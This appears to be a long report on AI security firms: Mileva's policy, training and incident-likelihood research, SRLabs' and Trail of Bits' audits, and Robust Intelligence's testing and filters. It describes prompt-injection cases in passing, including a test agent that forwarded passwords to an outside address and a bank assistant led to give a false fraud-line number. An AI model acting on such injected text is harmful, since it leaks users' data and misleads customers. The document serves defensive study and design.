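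Malware Security's record with government probably helped Mileva, its two-year-old partner, which had little record of its own. According to Stoago, Malware Security has won more than 60 federal contracts since 2018, worth about A$34 million, and 84 per cent of the money came from the Signals Directorate, Farlow's former employer. HerCanberra's description of the win as a small firm's victory over the big consultancies is therefore a little too simple.

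### What an AI security policy settles

Suppose a supplier updates a statistics agency's office software and adds a button that records and summarizes meetings. A manager there should be able to find out from an AI security policy whether to use it.

The policy first has to specify which tools staff may use and with what data. A leaked summary of a meeting about desk allocation would do little harm, but a trader who got next week's inflation figure from a leaked summary could make a great deal of money. Farlow argues that people need to know what they can put into ChatGPT, what they can't, and why. No list covers every case, and an employee who understands the reasons can judge the ones it leaves out.

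Farlow advises clients to assess the risks of every tool, including business software that turns on AI features by default. A rule that required an assessment only before a purchase would miss the new button, because it didn't involve one. The assessor would ask where the recordings go, who can read them, whether the supplier trains models on them, and whether text in a shared document could distort the summary. Farlow also tells clients to document their systems and the flow of data between them, which makes those questions much quicker to answer.

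The policy also has to name a person who can refuse the tool and who stays responsible for it when the supplier changes the model. Farlow says potential clients often tell her that they use Microsoft and that Microsoft is responsible for their security. Kumar and colleagues heard much the same in 2020 from organisations that rented models. A supplier can protect its own servers, but it cannot know which of a customer's meetings are confidential.

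An agency's AI rules also need to cover outside contractors. Otherwise, the agency could ban a tool in its own offices while a contractor used it on the same records. The AI framework of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for example, applies to every organisation with a signed agreement to deliver services for the department.

Such decisions can limit the damage from an attack before anybody tests the system. The Australian Bureau of Statistics built a chatbot to help the public with the August 2026 census. According to its *AI transparency statement* (2026), the chatbot draws on a pre-written knowledge base, doesn't learn from what users type and removes any personal details they enter. Someone who manipulated it might get it to give a wrong answer about the census, but would find few personal records to steal. The Bureau was already planning a public trial of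 a census chatbot in July 2025, so Mileva may have had no part in the design.

Farlow told Pandagle that Mileva first assesses how mature an organisation's approach is and then adds controls step by step. This is sensible for a client that has no list of its AI tools, because a long policy would be hard to enforce on tools nobody has listed.

### Training, and whether it changes anything

Farlow considers lack of knowledge the most common gap in organisations that adopt AI quickly, ahead of any missing technical control. She sells training, which gives her a reason to think so, but other firms have seen the same gap. Trail of Bits wrote in *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings* (2024) that its clients' security teams knew too little about where machine learning meets the rest of a computer system. It aimed its course at those teams. Mileva also trains executives, and the Bureau's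 programme was to be mandatory.

Mileva trains executives with realistic attack scenarios instead of click-through slides. Farlow wants to sharpen their judgement, not to turn them into engineers. For example, an executive might have to decide whether to shut down a customer assistant that has started giving out a false phone number, before anyone knows how many people have seen the number.

Farlow says the firm judges training by changes in behaviour and doesn't rely on quizzes. This is the right standard, because an employee can answer correctly that confidential figures don't belong in a public chatbot and still paste them in when a deadline is close. It is also harder to meet. An agency could count how many new AI tools staff submit for assessment before using them, or how often they report odd output, but both numbers would rise if staff used more AI. A fairer test would be to train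 half the teams in March and the rest in September, and compare the two groups before the second is trained.

The only public evidence that Mileva's work affected the Bureau is that the Bureau tightened its published rules on AI at around the time of Mileva's contract. The July 2026 statement requires all staff who use AI to complete AI training and agree to directives on acceptable use. The July 2025 version, which ANU Cybernetics has preserved in an online tracker, has neither requirement and mentions only that the Bureau had provided training in AI fundamentals.

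That is suggestive, but the timing would fit equally well if the new rules came from a 2025 plan for the whole Australian public service, under which the Bureau also appointed a chief AI officer. The 2026 statement does not mention Mileva, and the "AI training" it refers to may not include the security course. A training requirement also doesn't show that anyone behaves differently afterwards. The Bureau says it will monitor its AI through performance measures, user reports of anomalies and periodic reviews, and those records could eventually show whether staff have become better at noticing problems. Neither the statement nor Farlow's interviews give any figures.

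### How late payment nearly closed the firm

Farlow took no venture capital because she didn't want investors pressing her to put short-term profit ahead of security. The firm therefore depended heavily on money from clients, which came late because large organisations took a long time to approve contracts and then had long payment terms. The Bureau paid only at the end of delivery, and Farlow told Pandagle that she sold her house to keep the company running and pay her team.

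UNSW BusinessThink describes a related crisis in which Mileva had staff, advisers, some investment and signed contracts, but not enough cash to pay people to do the work. Farlow went without a salary to pay them, but eventually had to let most of the team go. Neither interview dates the redundancies, so it isn't clear whether they came before or after the sale of the house.

A firm can win profitable work and still run out of money. Suppose a firm spends A$40,000 a month on staff and its office. A client takes three months to approve a A$500,000 contract, the work takes six months, and the client pays a month after delivery. The contract earns A$100,000 more than the firm spends over those ten months, but the firm has to cover A$400,000 in costs before it receives anything. If the client paid 30 per cent on signing, that sum would fall to A$250,000. A large consultancy can cover the gap from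 its other contracts, which gives it an advantage in government tenders regardless of how much it knows about AI.

Farlow says the firm now has steady consulting and training work and a more sustainable business model, and that she pays herself. Her accounts come from profiles that celebrate her career, and they include no turnover or staff numbers. Her account of running out of money is believable, since few founders would invent that. A firm in this position can't easily pay for a year of research that no client has ordered, so Mileva found a grant for it.

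### How often do AI security incidents happen?

The bank's testers could estimate how often an attack works by repeating it, but this doesn't measure how often people will try it. *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, from MINT Lab (a research group on the ethics and governance of AI at the Australian National University), describes a Mileva project on that second question. The analysis argues that researchers had studied the severity of AI security incidents at length but had done very little on their likelihood.

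The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, gave the project US$50,000. This was a modest grant for Foresight, whose previous grants ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, according to its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025). Farlow led the work and Tania Sadhani, an honours student in machine learning at the Australian National University, was the researcher. Seth Lazar of MINT Lab and Tim Lynar of UNSW Canberra advised them.

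The team searched existing databases of AI incidents for those that involved an attack, and added details to each. In *Episode 14* of their podcast, Farlow and Sadhani announced an interim report with part of the dataset, and asked listeners for more data and for comments on the risk modelling. They discussed the final report in *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?* about six months later. The podcast also advertises Mileva's training and advice, so the research doubles as marketing. This is normal for a consultancy, but a university group would have had less reason to do it.

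MINT Lab's *MINT Seminar Dec 5* announced that the team had made its framework open source, and described it as combining real-world data with Bayesian modelling. A Bayesian model starts with an initial estimate of how common something is, called the prior, and adjusts it as observations come in. This suits rare events, because an organisation with no incidents on record still gets an estimate above zero. But when there are few observations, the estimate can depend heavily on the prior.

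Farlow presented the results at the Black Hat MEA security conference in December 2025. The talk's abstract, on Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow* page, reports 91 recorded AI security incidents and several statistical models. It identifies trends such as attackers using poisoned data to get malware past AI-based detectors, or hiding malicious code in freely available models. These trends are useful for a threat model because they show what real attackers have done. The abstract doesn't give the probability that a particular kind of organisation will have an incident, which is the number a client would want.

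It does make the bold claim that cyber security will soon be a subset of AI security. Farlow had argued nearly the reverse in 2023. Perhaps she means that AI will soon be part of almost every computer system, so protecting any system will involve protecting AI. But servers would still need patching, and a lost password would still let a thief in. A count of 91 incidents can't show which field contains the other. Farlow's 2023 view is more useful to a client because it implies that an existing security team can take on the work.

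### What 91 incidents can and cannot tell a client

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many organisations could have had one, and over what period. Suppose, for illustration, that the 91 incidents happened over three years among 10,000 organisations that used AI in a way worth attacking. The rate would be about one incident a year for every 330 organisations. With 100,000 such organisations, the rate would be about one a year for every 3,300.

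Some incidents never reach a database, because a company may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it. If only one incident in 50 became public, the rate among the 10,000 organisations would rise to about one incident a year for every seven organisations. The same 91 cases are therefore consistent with either a risk that a board could ignore or one that should worry it, depending on two numbers that nobody knows well.

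Better incident records would make risk easier to estimate. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard set of questions about each AI security incident, including which security measures were in place, whether the attacker got round them, how the incident affected the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether other AI systems might have the same weakness. An insurer could use the answers to leave incidents that its own controls would have stopped out of its estimate. It would still need to know how many organisations had the same controls and no incident.

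Some researchers ask experts instead of counting incidents. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers invited 20 specialists in AI and cyber security to estimate how much a model's skill would improve an attacker's chance of developing and deploying malware. Eleven accepted and nine attended, but two left after the first hour, so only seven took part throughout. The researchers measured skill by the hardest security exercise the model could solve, and hardness by how long the first human team had taken to solve it. They then fitted a curve to the estimates using a Bayesian method that gave less weight to points where the experts disagreed. One judgement from the workshop was that the models of the time might raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 to 10 per cent. Models have since improved so much that this figure is out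 of date, but the method can be repeated with new ones.

Expert judgement can cover threats that have not happened yet, which an incident database can't. It also addresses a different question, because the experts estimated whether an attack would succeed, not how many attackers would try. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which break an event into linked steps and give each step a probability that depends on the ones before it. An analyst could use incident records for some steps and expert estimates for the rest. Sadhani seems to be thinking along similar lines. The Meetup notice for her 2026 talk, *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*, lists using benchmarks to estimate likelihood as a discussion topic.

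### A worked estimate

The following example uses a standard textbook method, not Mileva's model, to show how an organisation might estimate its risk and how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

An Australian insurer has used an AI assistant to handle claims for three years and has recorded no security incidents. It wants to estimate λ, the average number of incidents a year. It assumes that incidents arrive independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). It expresses its prior belief about λ as a gamma distribution, Gamma(*a*, *b*), with mean *a*/*b*. This prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* incidents in *b* years.

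The insurer chooses Gamma(1, 2), which has a mean of 0.5 incidents a year, or one every two years. After n incidents in t years, Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + n, b + t). After three years with no incidents, the distribution is therefore Gamma(1, 5), and the mean falls to 0.2 incidents a year.

The chance of at least one incident next year is 1 − (b/(b + 1))ᵃ, using the updated values of a and b. Here that is 1 − 5/6, or 16.7 per cent. This is slightly below 20 per cent because the average of 0.2 incidents a year allows for two or more in the same year. If each incident costs A$2 million, the expected yearly loss is 0.2 × A$2 million, or A$400,000.

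This is less precise than it looks, because the insurer has very little data. Under Gamma(1, 5) there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 0.6 a year, three times the mean. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions, given the same record of three clean years.

| Assumption | Updated belief | Mean incidents a year | Chance of at least one next year | Expected yearly loss |
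|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, Gamma(1, 2) | Gamma(1, 5) | 0.20 | 16.7% | A$400,000 |
| Incidents are rarer: prior Gamma(1, 10) | Gamma(1, 13) | 0.08 | 7.1% | A$154,000 |
| Original prior mean, held less firmly: Gamma(0.5, 1) | Gamma(0.5, 4) | 0.13 | 10.6% | A$250,000 |
| Original prior mean, held more firmly: Gamma(5, 10) | Gamma(5, 13) | 0.38 | 31.0% | A$769,000 |
| Original prior, but the insurer notices only half of incidents | Gamma(1, 3.5) | 0.29 | 22.2% | A$571,000 |
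| Original prior, but the insurer notices only a quarter of incidents | Gamma(1, 2.75) | 0.36 | 26.7% | A$727,000 |

Two analysts can both start by expecting the insurer to have one incident every two years, yet estimate its losses at A$250,000 and A$769,000 after three years without an incident. The estimates differ only because the first analyst was less sure of the starting rate and so lowered it more. A consultant who presents such an estimate should therefore show the client the prior and explain where it came from. Public incident data could supply the prior if somebody worked out how many organisations the data represent.

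Under-reporting makes a clean record weaker evidence of low risk. If the insurer notices only half of all incidents, three clean years count as one and a half, so b rises from 2 to 3.5 instead of 5. If it would notice none, the record provides no evidence and the expected loss stays at the initial A$1 million. Better monitoring could therefore lower the estimate even if it prevented no attacks. These calculations assume that unnoticed incidents cost as much as the others, which may be too pessimistic.

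The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* describes a rise in AI-related vulnerabilities, with more than 6,000 identified. Trend Micro sells security products and a vulnerability is not an incident, but more known weaknesses give attackers more to exploit. The insurer's assistant has probably changed as well. If it could only answer questions in its first year and can now approve payments, incidents from that first year are a poor guide to the next. To allow for this, the insurer could count each past year as half a year, which gives the same result as assuming it noticed only half the incidents.

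Attackers also choose their targets, so an average rate can mislead an organisation with something unusually valuable to steal. *Practical AI Security*, published by No Starch Press, describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to break into guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. Almost a year after the head of a mining company stayed there, they used access to his email to have millions of dollars sent to their account. A model based on ordinary companies would have produced a low risk estimate for that firm.

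The A$2 million average could also describe very different risks. Every incident could cost about that much, or 19 in 20 could cost A$100,000 and the other A$38.1 million. The expected yearly loss is A$400,000 either way, but a small insurer might not survive a A$38.1 million loss, so it should look at the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

A rough estimate can still help with a decision if the decision would be the same across the plausible range. Suppose a consultancy offers the insurer AI security training for A$100,000 a year and expects it to halve the number of incidents. On the original estimate, the training saves A$200,000 a year and is worth buying. If incidents are as rare as in the second row of the table, it saves only A$77,000, which is less than its price. The insurer would also want to know why the consultancy expects training to halve incidents, and would need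 the kind of before-and-after figures on staff behaviour that are missing from the public record at the Bureau.

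## How Trail of Bits and SRLabs test the systems around a model

Trail of Bits is a New York security firm founded in 2012. SRLabs (Security Research Labs) is a German firm that now belongs to the security group Allurity. Both treat a model as one part of a system that also includes servers, user accounts, stored data and connections to other software, and they look for weaknesses in all of it.

### Why SRLabs tests the model last

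SRLabs' service page, *AI Security*, lists four testing steps in the order an attacker would meet them. Testers first look for anything that outsiders can reach but shouldn't, such as an administration page. Then they check what the assistant's own account is allowed to do. Next they examine the application around the model, including the services it calls and where it keeps its logs. They attack the model last, along with its tools and its memory of earlier sessions.

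The second step matters because anyone who manipulates an assistant can use whatever access it has. SRLabs describes a hypothetical help-desk assistant that needs only to read the user's own support ticket and search public help articles, but can also read every other ticket and the internal wiki, and manage user accounts. SRLabs says the example reflects what its testers find.

The testers start as ordinary users, then work with knowledge of the assistant's instructions and tools, and finally with the full source code. This covers both an attacker who has only a login and the better-informed attacker whom academic researchers often assume. The testers also compare the description of each tool given to the model with what the tool does, because a calendar tool could return the right dates while copying files to someone else.

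### When prompt injection does damage

According to SRLabs, prompt injection can cause damage only when the assistant has access to private data, untrusted content reaches the model, and there is a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the same combination in 2025 as the "lethal trifecta".

An email assistant usually has all three. It reads an inbox that may hold contracts and passwords, any stranger can send it text, and it can send messages itself. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a test in which Itay Yashar of the security firm Varonis gave an AI agent an inbox containing fake passwords and customer records and ran four phishing simulations. The agent failed both tests that relied on social engineering (deceiving the recipient), and forwarded passwords and access keys to an outside address.

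The owner could add a filter that tries to recognise malicious messages, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one gets through. SRLabs therefore calls prompt injection an architecture problem, "not something a guardrail fixes". The owner can instead redesign the assistant so that one of the three conditions no longer holds:

| Condition removed | Change to the email assistant | What the user loses | What could still go wrong |
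|---|---|---|---|
| A way to send data out | It writes drafts, and only the user can send them | Automatic replies | The user sends a draft without reading it, or the assistant leaks data through a web link that loads automatically |
| Untrusted content | It reads only messages from colleagues | Help with outside mail | A colleague forwards a stranger's message |
| Access to private data | It sees only the message it is answering | Searches of old mail | The message is itself confidential |

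The first change is probably the least disruptive for most users. It works because the mail server blocks anything the assistant tries to send, however the attacker words the message. The bank's lookup service became safe in the same way, by checking the customer's identity itself. Filters are still useful where a company can't give up any of the three conditions. Gray Swan's competitions, covered later, measure how often attacks succeed.

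SRLabs goes too far, though, in saying that prompt injection needs all three conditions to cause damage. These are the conditions for stealing data, which is only one kind of damage. At the bank, a payment message led the assistant to give a customer a false fraud-line number, and no data left the bank. An email assistant that can only write drafts could still put a fraudster's account number into an invoice. The owner also has to consider what the assistant can change and what people will believe because the assistant told them.

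### The ordinary way in

SRLabs says the easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested has been an ordinary flaw, such as a debug endpoint left on or an account with too many privileges. A debug endpoint is an address where programmers can see a system's internal details while fixing it. The firm is summarizing its own cases, and it hasn't published how many deployments it tested or how many had each problem. It says its study of how common such problems are is still to come. Testers who check settings and accounts first will tend to find problems there first, which may make those problems look more dominant than they are.

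SRLabs has published one case in detail. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* (Rehme, Piontek and Marx, March 2026) describes a large organisation's public AI assistant that was running in debug mode. An error page showed the administrator's username and password, which let the researchers read every conversation, open users' files and change how the assistant behaved. They also found working login tokens from the organisation's identity system, one of which opened staff profiles in a directory of millions of accounts. They didn't have to manipulate the model. The organisation fixed the problems before SRLabs published.

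Nobody had hired SRLabs to do this, so there was no prior agreement on how far the researchers could go. The firm describes it as "One case, not a population", and outsiders can't check the account because SRLabs doesn't name the organisation.

Rehme and colleagues blame the pressure to launch AI products quickly, which keeps attention on the model and away from the servers around it. They add that assistants collect powerful credentials because they need access to documents, calendars and identity systems. This second reason is more specific to AI. The leaked administrator's password exposed a whole workforce, whereas one for a restaurant's website might only let someone edit the site. Williams (2026) reported a similar problem in *AI Autopsy*, where two conventional flaws in Chainlit, a popular framework for building AI applications, could together expose data and cloud accounts. Such cases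 make SRLabs' claim plausible but can't show how often it holds.

### What Trail of Bits delivers

Trail of Bits gives each client a report that rates every finding by its severity and by how hard it is to exploit, and describes how an attacker might do so. The company's *AI/ML Security* page lists several other deliverables meant to stay useful after the consultants leave.

Clients get a set of rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, programs that search source code for risky patterns. At the bank, such a rule could warn a programmer who wrote another service that fetched account records without checking who was asking. Clients also get test tools they can rerun themselves, which would have helped the bank when the AI developer replaced its model. Longer-term recommendations address how the client works. For example, the bank might require a security review before it connects any new data source to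 the assistant.

The consultants present the findings in person and retest the fixes. According to a table on the page, the "status quo" at other firms includes few of these things. Trail of Bits made the comparison itself and doesn't name the rivals, so the table is best read as advertising. The company's published reports are better evidence of how it works.

### The safetensors review

A trained model consists largely of numbers, which developers save in a file for others to load. PyTorch, a popular toolkit, used a Python module called pickle to save and load these files, and a pickle file can run hidden code as it loads. Someone who downloaded a malicious model could therefore lose control of their computer. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where anyone can share models, created the safetensors format to prevent this.

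Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI wanted outside confirmation that the safetensors format was safe before making it their default. EleutherAI engaged Trail of Bits. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) records that two consultants reviewed the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. They read the source code, ran automated checks and wrote tests that saved and reloaded randomly generated data to see whether the data changed. They wanted to know whether an attacker could run code or crash the library, whether it checked its inputs properly, and whether the format's rules were clear enough for different programs to read a file the same way.

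The team rated three of its ten findings medium severity, three low and three informational, and left one undetermined. The most notable was that the library accepted files with extra data after the model. An attacker could use this to make a file that two programs would load as different models, so a company might inspect a harmless model and then run a tampered one. To demonstrate this, the team made the PDF of its report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files.

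On 26 April the consultants checked Hugging Face's fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. One fix made the library reject files with extra data, but for two of the nine findings Hugging Face only improved the documentation. It had also fixed the tenth, but reversed the change because the stricter rule rejected valid models produced by other software.

The finding of undetermined severity concerned a script that converted old files to safetensors. The script had to load each old file first, which let a malicious file run its code. Dahlgren and colleagues couldn't rate it because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its platform or what protections it had there. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. The security firm HiddenLayer later studied Hugging Face's conversion service and, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *Some Models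 Pose Security Risk*, used a malicious PyTorch model to show how someone could compromise safetensors. The conversion service could therefore put people at risk even if the format itself was sound.

EleutherAI announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That is stronger than the consultants' conclusion. They wrote that they had found "significant flaws" and warned that a time-limited review could not list every problem. In its post, EleutherAI conceded that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. It also correctly reported the most important result, that the consultants found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code, which the format was created to prevent.

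### LeftoverLocals

The safetensors team examined one library for a client, whereas LeftoverLocals came from Trail of Bits' own research and affected hardware from several manufacturers. Tyler Sorensen, who found it, was both an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a member of the firm's AI team. In the conference talk *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen (2024) dates both the start of the job at Trail of Bits and the discovery to summer 2023. The other researcher on LeftoverLocals was Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on the safetensors review.

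Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows that an attacker could reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user of the same machine. Language models usually run on graphics chips, or GPUs, which hold the data they are working on in a small, fast area called local memory. Some GPUs did not reliably clear this memory between programs, so the attacker's program could read what the model had left there.

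On one large AMD chip, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the chip ran a piece of a program. A query to a model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 megabytes, which is consistent with a leak of 5.5 megabytes for each of the model's roughly 33 layers. The reconstructed answers had some missing, repeated or wrong words but still clearly revealed what the chatbot had told the user.

The researchers made the demonstration easier by replacing one calculation in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model, with a version that used local memory in a more typical way. They said a more complex attack would work without this change, but they didn't demonstrate one.

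The attacker also had to run a program on the victim's machine at the same time as the victim. Trail of Bits thought cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a chip in a way that allowed this, though it couldn't be certain. The attack worked on phones only in particular circumstances, and web browsers appeared to be safe. The main danger was therefore to people who shared a computer, such as colleagues using one server to run a private chatbot.

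Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. Their position when it published, in January 2024, was as follows:

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in the A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| AMD | Yes | Still affected; AMD was considering what to do |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Patch available for some devices |
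| Imagination | Yes, according to Google; Trail of Bits saw no leak on its own test device | Fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA | No fix needed |
| Arm | No, according to Arm | No fix needed |
| Intel | No leak in the tests | No reply from Intel |

Trail of Bits used coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and gives them time before publishing. On 8 September 2023 it reported LeftoverLocals to the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passes such reports to manufacturers. Trail of Bits planned to publish on 11 December but postponed to 16 January after some manufacturers asked for more time. By its count, manufacturers had 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes. Apple first replied three days before the new date.

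Publishing while AMD's chips were still vulnerable let attackers read the details too. But if publication had waited for every manufacturer, people who shared these machines would have gone on trusting them, and a company that ignored the report could have delayed the warning for everyone. A fixed deadline with one extension seems a reasonable compromise, particularly for an attack that needed access to the same machine.

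Unlike the bank's main finding, LeftoverLocals was new enough to publish as research, and it built on university work. Academics had already shown that NVIDIA chips leaked memory between programs, and Trail of Bits suggested that earlier work might be why it saw no leak on NVIDIA's chips. The earlier researchers had studied only NVIDIA and hadn't considered widely used applications such as language models. The academic paper, *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024), is essentially a copy of the firm's blog post. The firm published the post first, so manufacturers and users didn't have to wait for an academic conference.

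### The OpenClaw audit

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a review of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messages. The review took three person-weeks and was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) reported the programme's launch in June.

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenClaw's developers fixed all the findings that needed action. Many of the flaws concerned permissions. In some cases, OpenClaw failed to carry a user's permissions through the several steps of a request. In others, it checked permission for one thing and then acted on another. The audit also showed that an agent on a long task needs to keep checking its permissions,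 because its owner may withdraw access partway through. Developers can fix these problems in ordinary code, without having to make the model better at resisting manipulation.

ClawBeat's article is an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the full safetensors report. According to the article, Trail of Bits used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for flaws and had its experts review the results. Trail of Bits lists the project as "OpenAI OpenClaw". OpenAI therefore ran the programme, made the search tool and was connected to the software under review, which is a good reason to read the findings and not just the totals.

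Three person-weeks could not have covered everything in a system like this. Earlier in 2026, the security firm AISLE counted 73 disclosed flaws in OpenClaw. Its own AI system had found 15 of them, one of which was critical.

### How the research feeds services and training

Trail of Bits ended its account of LeftoverLocals by calling for more testing and auditing of graphics chips, and the company now lists these chips among the hardware it assesses. The evidence justified the recommendation, which also served the company's commercial interests.

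Research also produces tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm spent six months having AI agents build software to prepare for one review. The review covered Miden, a non-AI system that runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran correctly. The tools found flaws, including one that could have let an attacker steal account holders' money. The firm has put the tools online, so other people can also use them to check Miden.

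Trail of Bits' two-day AI security course covers much of the same ground as the firm's research. It teaches security engineers, machine learning engineers and IT staff how companies train, package and deploy models, and then how to find weaknesses, write threat models and choose protections. The safetensors review would make a good case study on packaging, and LeftoverLocals on deployment, although the course announcement mentions neither. The library entry for the review, Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), lists a related 2025 talk, *From Polyglots to Prompt Injections*. A polyglot is a file that different programs read as different things, so the firm was apparently still drawing lessons from the review's finding about polyglots two years later.

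Published reviews also help win clients. Trail of Bits (2025) turned its audit of Gradio, another Hugging Face project, into a case study with praise from the client and a link to the full report, which lets potential clients judge the work for themselves.

### Why a published audit can be checked

The safetensors report identifies the exact version of the code that the consultants examined, explains their reasoning and links each finding to the changes Hugging Face made. Since the code is public, other engineers can repeat the tests. Readers can also see that Hugging Face addressed one "resolved" finding only by adding a warning message, or compare EleutherAI's headline with what the consultants wrote. Nobody outside the bank could do any of this with its report, because the report and the code are private.

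But publication usually depends on the client. Trail of Bits released the safetensors report at EleutherAI's request, after all three organisations had agreed. Clients have less reason to agree when the results are embarrassing, so published audits probably make the average system look safer than it is. Published audits also tend to cover open-source software.

Trail of Bits advertises that "We publish everything", but its AI page lists only four public reviews since 2023. Those reviews took 14 person-weeks in total, about three and a half times as much work as the bank's engagement. The list leaves out Gradio. Since the firm already had more than 100 employees in 2023, it has almost certainly done far more AI work than that for clients who kept the results private.

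## How Robust Intelligence turned research into a product owned by Cisco

A Harvard professor and a former student founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, and Cisco, the American networking company, bought it in 2024. The firm sold software that could repeat its tests whenever a client's model changed, along with a filter that checked the model's inputs and outputs between tests. A Trail of Bits review, by contrast, describes a system as it was in a particular week or month.

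### From a Harvard seminar to a first customer

Yaron Singer studied what happens when an algorithm relies on predictions from a machine learning model. A route planner, for example, predicts how long each street will take, then calculates the fastest route as if those predictions were facts. If the predictions are slightly wrong, the route may not be the fastest. In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Warner traces the idea to an earlier start-up of Singer's, whose system kept producing wrong answers. Sequoia Capital, an early investor in Robust Intelligence, published Warner's account, so it is friendly to the company.

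Singer joined Harvard in 2013. Kojin Oshiba, an undergraduate, got permission to take his graduate seminar, and the two wrote papers together. They started Robust Intelligence in summer 2019 while Singer was on unpaid leave, according to Calcalist's *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*. Harvard's *Prof. Yaron Singer* page lists him as faculty until 2022.

JPMorgan Chase turned down a pilot in 2019 because one of its engineers saw no need for the product. The travel company Expedia became the first customer in September 2020, although the founders had only a realistic mock-up to show it. They hoped contract negotiations would be slow enough for their engineers to finish the real software. Three months before delivery, seven of the twelve employees left. Warner writes that they were discouraged because the firm had won only one customer in a year and a half. However,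 Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m* reports that the firm had ten clients when it announced its first funding. Perhaps some of the ten were on unpaid trials.

### What the early product checked

Singer's examples from early 2022 are mostly about bad data. An insurer's model expects a customer's age but receives the birth year, and treats the customer as 1,985 years old. An airline's fares arrive in yen when the model expects dollars. Robust Intelligence's software raised an alarm when new data fell outside the usual range.

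Singer told Calcalist that the software could have warned the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its pricing model failed during the pandemic. It might well have detected that houses were taking longer to sell. But that is easy to say in hindsight, and Zillow would still have had to act on the warning.

None of these examples involves an attacker. Expedia, too, wanted the product at least as much for quality control as for security. The same check would stop a clumsy attacker who entered an absurd value, but not a careful one who chose values that looked normal.

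The firm also sought government work. In March 2022 Robust Intelligence (2022) announced a US Air Force contract "for up to $950,000,000", for a programme to link command systems across the armed forces. That sum was a ceiling shared by many companies, 23 of which the Air Force added at once, according to GovCon Wire's *23 Vendors Added to $950M Air Force Joint All Domain C2 Support*. A place on the contract only allowed the firm to compete for orders, so the ceiling does not show what it earned.

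### The switch to language models

In January 2023, a consulting company was close to signing a contract worth at least a million dollars with Robust Intelligence. Then its chief executive came back from the World Economic Forum, where many people had been talking about language models, worried that Robust Intelligence's product was already out of date. Other customers also paused their spending. The worry was reasonable, because software can't check a sentence against a fixed range the way it can check that an age falls between 0 and 120.

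Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a prototype filter for language models in six weeks, and the firm planned a new version every six weeks after that. Within six months the whole company was working on it.

Robust Intelligence also found a research topic through a pilot with the new product's first paying customer. It found that companies often fine-tune models, or train them further on their own data, and that this can weaken the models' safeguards. Cisco lists the firm's research on this problem, on using AI to get past GPT-4's safeguards, and on extracting training data from chatbots. The fine-tuning research was useful to customers and also gave them a reason to buy repeated testing.

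### How testing and filtering work together

Robust Intelligence's platform tested models automatically, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. Its firewall checked every input and output, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*. The example below applies the general method to the bank's assistant, though the firm's version may have differed in detail.

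A test suite sends the assistant several thousand hostile inputs and records which ones make it do something the bank has forbidden, such as giving a customer a false phone number. If 200 succeed, engineers first look for failures that a simple rule can stop. For example, the filter can block any answer that gives a fraud-line number other than the bank's own.

Most attacks have no such obvious feature. For these, the engineers train a classifier, a model that scores each message by how closely it resembles an attack. They train it on both successful attacks and ordinary messages so that it learns the difference. The filter then blocks every message that scores above a chosen threshold, including new ones that resemble the old attacks.

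The engineers have to keep some of the 200 attacks out of the training data and use them to test the filter. A classifier usually recognises examples it has already seen, so its score on those would be misleadingly high.

They also have to test it on ordinary messages, because a filter can block harmless ones. A customer might paste in a suspicious text message and ask whether it really came from the bank. Such mistakes, called false positives, matter more than their rate suggests because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, 20 of which are attacks:

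| Filter setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 95% of attacks, blocks 1% of harmless messages | 19 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Medium: catches 80%, blocks 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% |
| Lenient: catches 50%, blocks 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

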